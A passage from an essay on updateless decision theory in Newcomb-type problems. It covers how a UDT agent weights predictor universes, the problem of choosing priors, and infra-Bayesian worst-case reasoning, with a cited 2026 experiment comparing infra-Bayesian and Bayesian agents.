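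The agent can still respond differently to different inputs, which the calculation with *w* and *u* didn't allow. Suppose that matching predictors have a weight of 0.01 and post a notice saying they have read the agent's code. In the remaining universes, the predictors post a notice saying they tossed a coin. The agent can take one box when it sees the code notice and both when it sees the coin notice. On average, this earns $990 more than always taking one box. The predictors with the agent's code stay on its list, but it gives them no weight when it sees the coin notice because nothing it does in response to that notice affects them.

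This works only if the predictors with the code base their decisions solely on the agent's response to the code notice. They might instead all run S on the *coin* notice and fill their boxes only if S takes one box there. Taking both boxes on seeing the coin notice would then still gain $990, but it would cost 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The agent should therefore take one box even when the coin notice is true and the predictor in front of it knows nothing, whereas an updating agent would take both. Being able to tell universes apart by their input thus often, but not always, lets a UDT agent act on evidence that its predictor is ignorant.

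### Whether the agent can trust its weights

The argument so far takes the weights as given, and nobody has shown how to choose them. One common proposal gives simpler universes more weight, for example by halving a universe's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. If turning a matching predictor into a contrary one takes one extra bit, *u* is half of *w*, and one-boxing requires *w* to be greater than 0.002. If it takes ten bits, *u* is less than a thousandth of *w*, and the required *w* is only just above 0.001. The number of bits depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can move *w* − *u* from one side of 0.001 to the other.

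The objection that the weights are arbitrary therefore stands, at least when *w* − *u* is near the threshold. But it doesn't support the ignorance assumption. Dismissing the predictors that know about UDT requires showing that their weight is small, which is impossible if the weights are arbitrary.

A designer could avoid the question by leaving these predictors off the list. Dai's algorithm allows this, but the agent would then act on the assumption without any reason to believe it. If the omitted predictors were its main reason to take one box, it would take both. A predictor that did understand UDT would foresee this and leave the box empty.

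In the comments on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, one reader worries that a UDT agent with a broad prior will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". Another asks whether other agents are any better off. A Bayesian agent that starts with a strong belief that God will reward it after death for not eating apples will never eat one, because nothing it sees during its life counts against this God. But a Bayesian agent can drop the many strange universes that conflict with its observations, whereas a UDT agent has to keep those whose outcomes depend on what it would do. Both agents need reasonable priors, but the UDT agent probably depends on them more.

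The strange predictors might cancel out. For every being that rewards one-boxing, the list contains an otherwise identical one that rewards two-boxing. If the two have equal weight, the agent can ignore both. But cancellation alone wouldn't justify one-boxing, because if every predictor had such a partner, *w* would equal *u* and the agent should take both boxes.

But no contrary predictor is as likely as the one the agent faces. The agent's input includes the rules and perhaps a long record in which one-boxers got rich. A contrary predictor could produce the same input only by lying about the rules and faking any record, which presumably takes a more complicated universe. Beings the agent has never heard of don't have to lie, so the argument for cancellation is stronger for them. Even so, this part of the objection remains open, because their weights would have to match very closely if some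 of them offer enormous prizes. With a prize of $1 trillion, a difference in weight of one in a billion is worth $1,000, as much as the transparent box.

A real agent also can't examine every universe. It may not need to, as long as it knows roughly how much weight it has left out and the prizes are the same everywhere. Suppose it has examined universes with 95% of the total weight, and these contribute 0.06 to *w* − *u*. If all the predictors it hasn't examined were contrary, they would reduce the difference to 0.01, and one-boxing would still be better. If the examined universes contribute only 0.03, the rest could reverse the choice, so the agent has to estimate what they contain. It can reasonably treat their predictors as independent when it has no evidence either way, but this approximation could be wrong.

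In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who researches the theory of AI alignment, points out a deeper limit on what the agent can examine. Omega simulates the agent in Newcomb-type problems, so the agent can't also simulate Omega. An agent that considers only universes it can simulate in full will therefore leave out those containing Omega, which matter most here. Dai's agent has to rely on its mathematical intuition for these.

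### Preparing for the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, which doesn't require a precise weight for every universe. The agent starts with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It judges each policy by the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which that payoff is highest. If the true universe fits any distribution in the set, the agent can expect at least that much.

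Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set would defeat its purpose, because the agent would again have a single prior and could go badly wrong in a universe that the prior doesn't cover. They discussed an agent that sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, each day. Its hypotheses include the correct pattern for even days, but none of them fits the odd days. Errors about odd days can prevent a Bayesian agent from ever learning the pattern for even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn that pattern without assuming anything about odd days.

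Under the ignorance assumption, the agent's choice depends on which predictors are in the set. If the agent is sure only that its predictor is between 90% and 99% accurate for both choices, the worst case is $900,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box without needing to know whether the predictor has heard of UDT. But if the set includes every predictor on Dai's list, one of them always leaves the box empty. The worst case is then $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. A matching predictor that knew this would also leave the box empty.

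An agent that covers every possibility in this way gives up the million to secure $1,000, which is hardly better than using badly chosen weights. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent compromise by using weights where it has grounds for them and the worst case elsewhere. Suppose the agent gives matching predictors a weight of 0.01 and assumes the worst case for the remaining 0.99. One-boxing is then worth at least 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing at least $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

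With this compromise, one-boxing is better whenever *w* is above 0.001, and *u* no longer matters. Contrary predictors would reward the agent for taking both boxes, but a cautious agent assumes the worst case, in which the box is empty whichever choice it makes. The agent still has to find a weight for the matching predictors, so the compromise reduces the problem of where weights come from but doesn't solve it.

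*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working version, tested on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The simulated predictor reads the agent's policy (its probability of taking one box) and forecasts it with a given accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. The usual rule gives the same threshold, because the ratio of the prizes is 0.1 and *a* − *b* reaches 0.1 at an accuracy of 0.55.

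The experiment shows that the agent can take into account that its policy affects the forecast. An evidential decision theorist would make the same choices. The experiment doesn't test caution about unknown predictors, because the agent knew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance and had nothing to learn.

Aryal and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by being cautious in a different game, with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 points on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign any probability to being in a risky world. Regret means how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

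| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts with the correct share | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts by assuming 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that starts with the correct share | 0.4 |

(The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the machine that currently looked better.) Caution helped a great deal when the alternative was a badly mistaken prior, but when most worlds were safe, it led to about a hundred times as much regret as a correct prior. An agent that prepares for hostile predictors would presumably have a similar disadvantage in a world with few of them.
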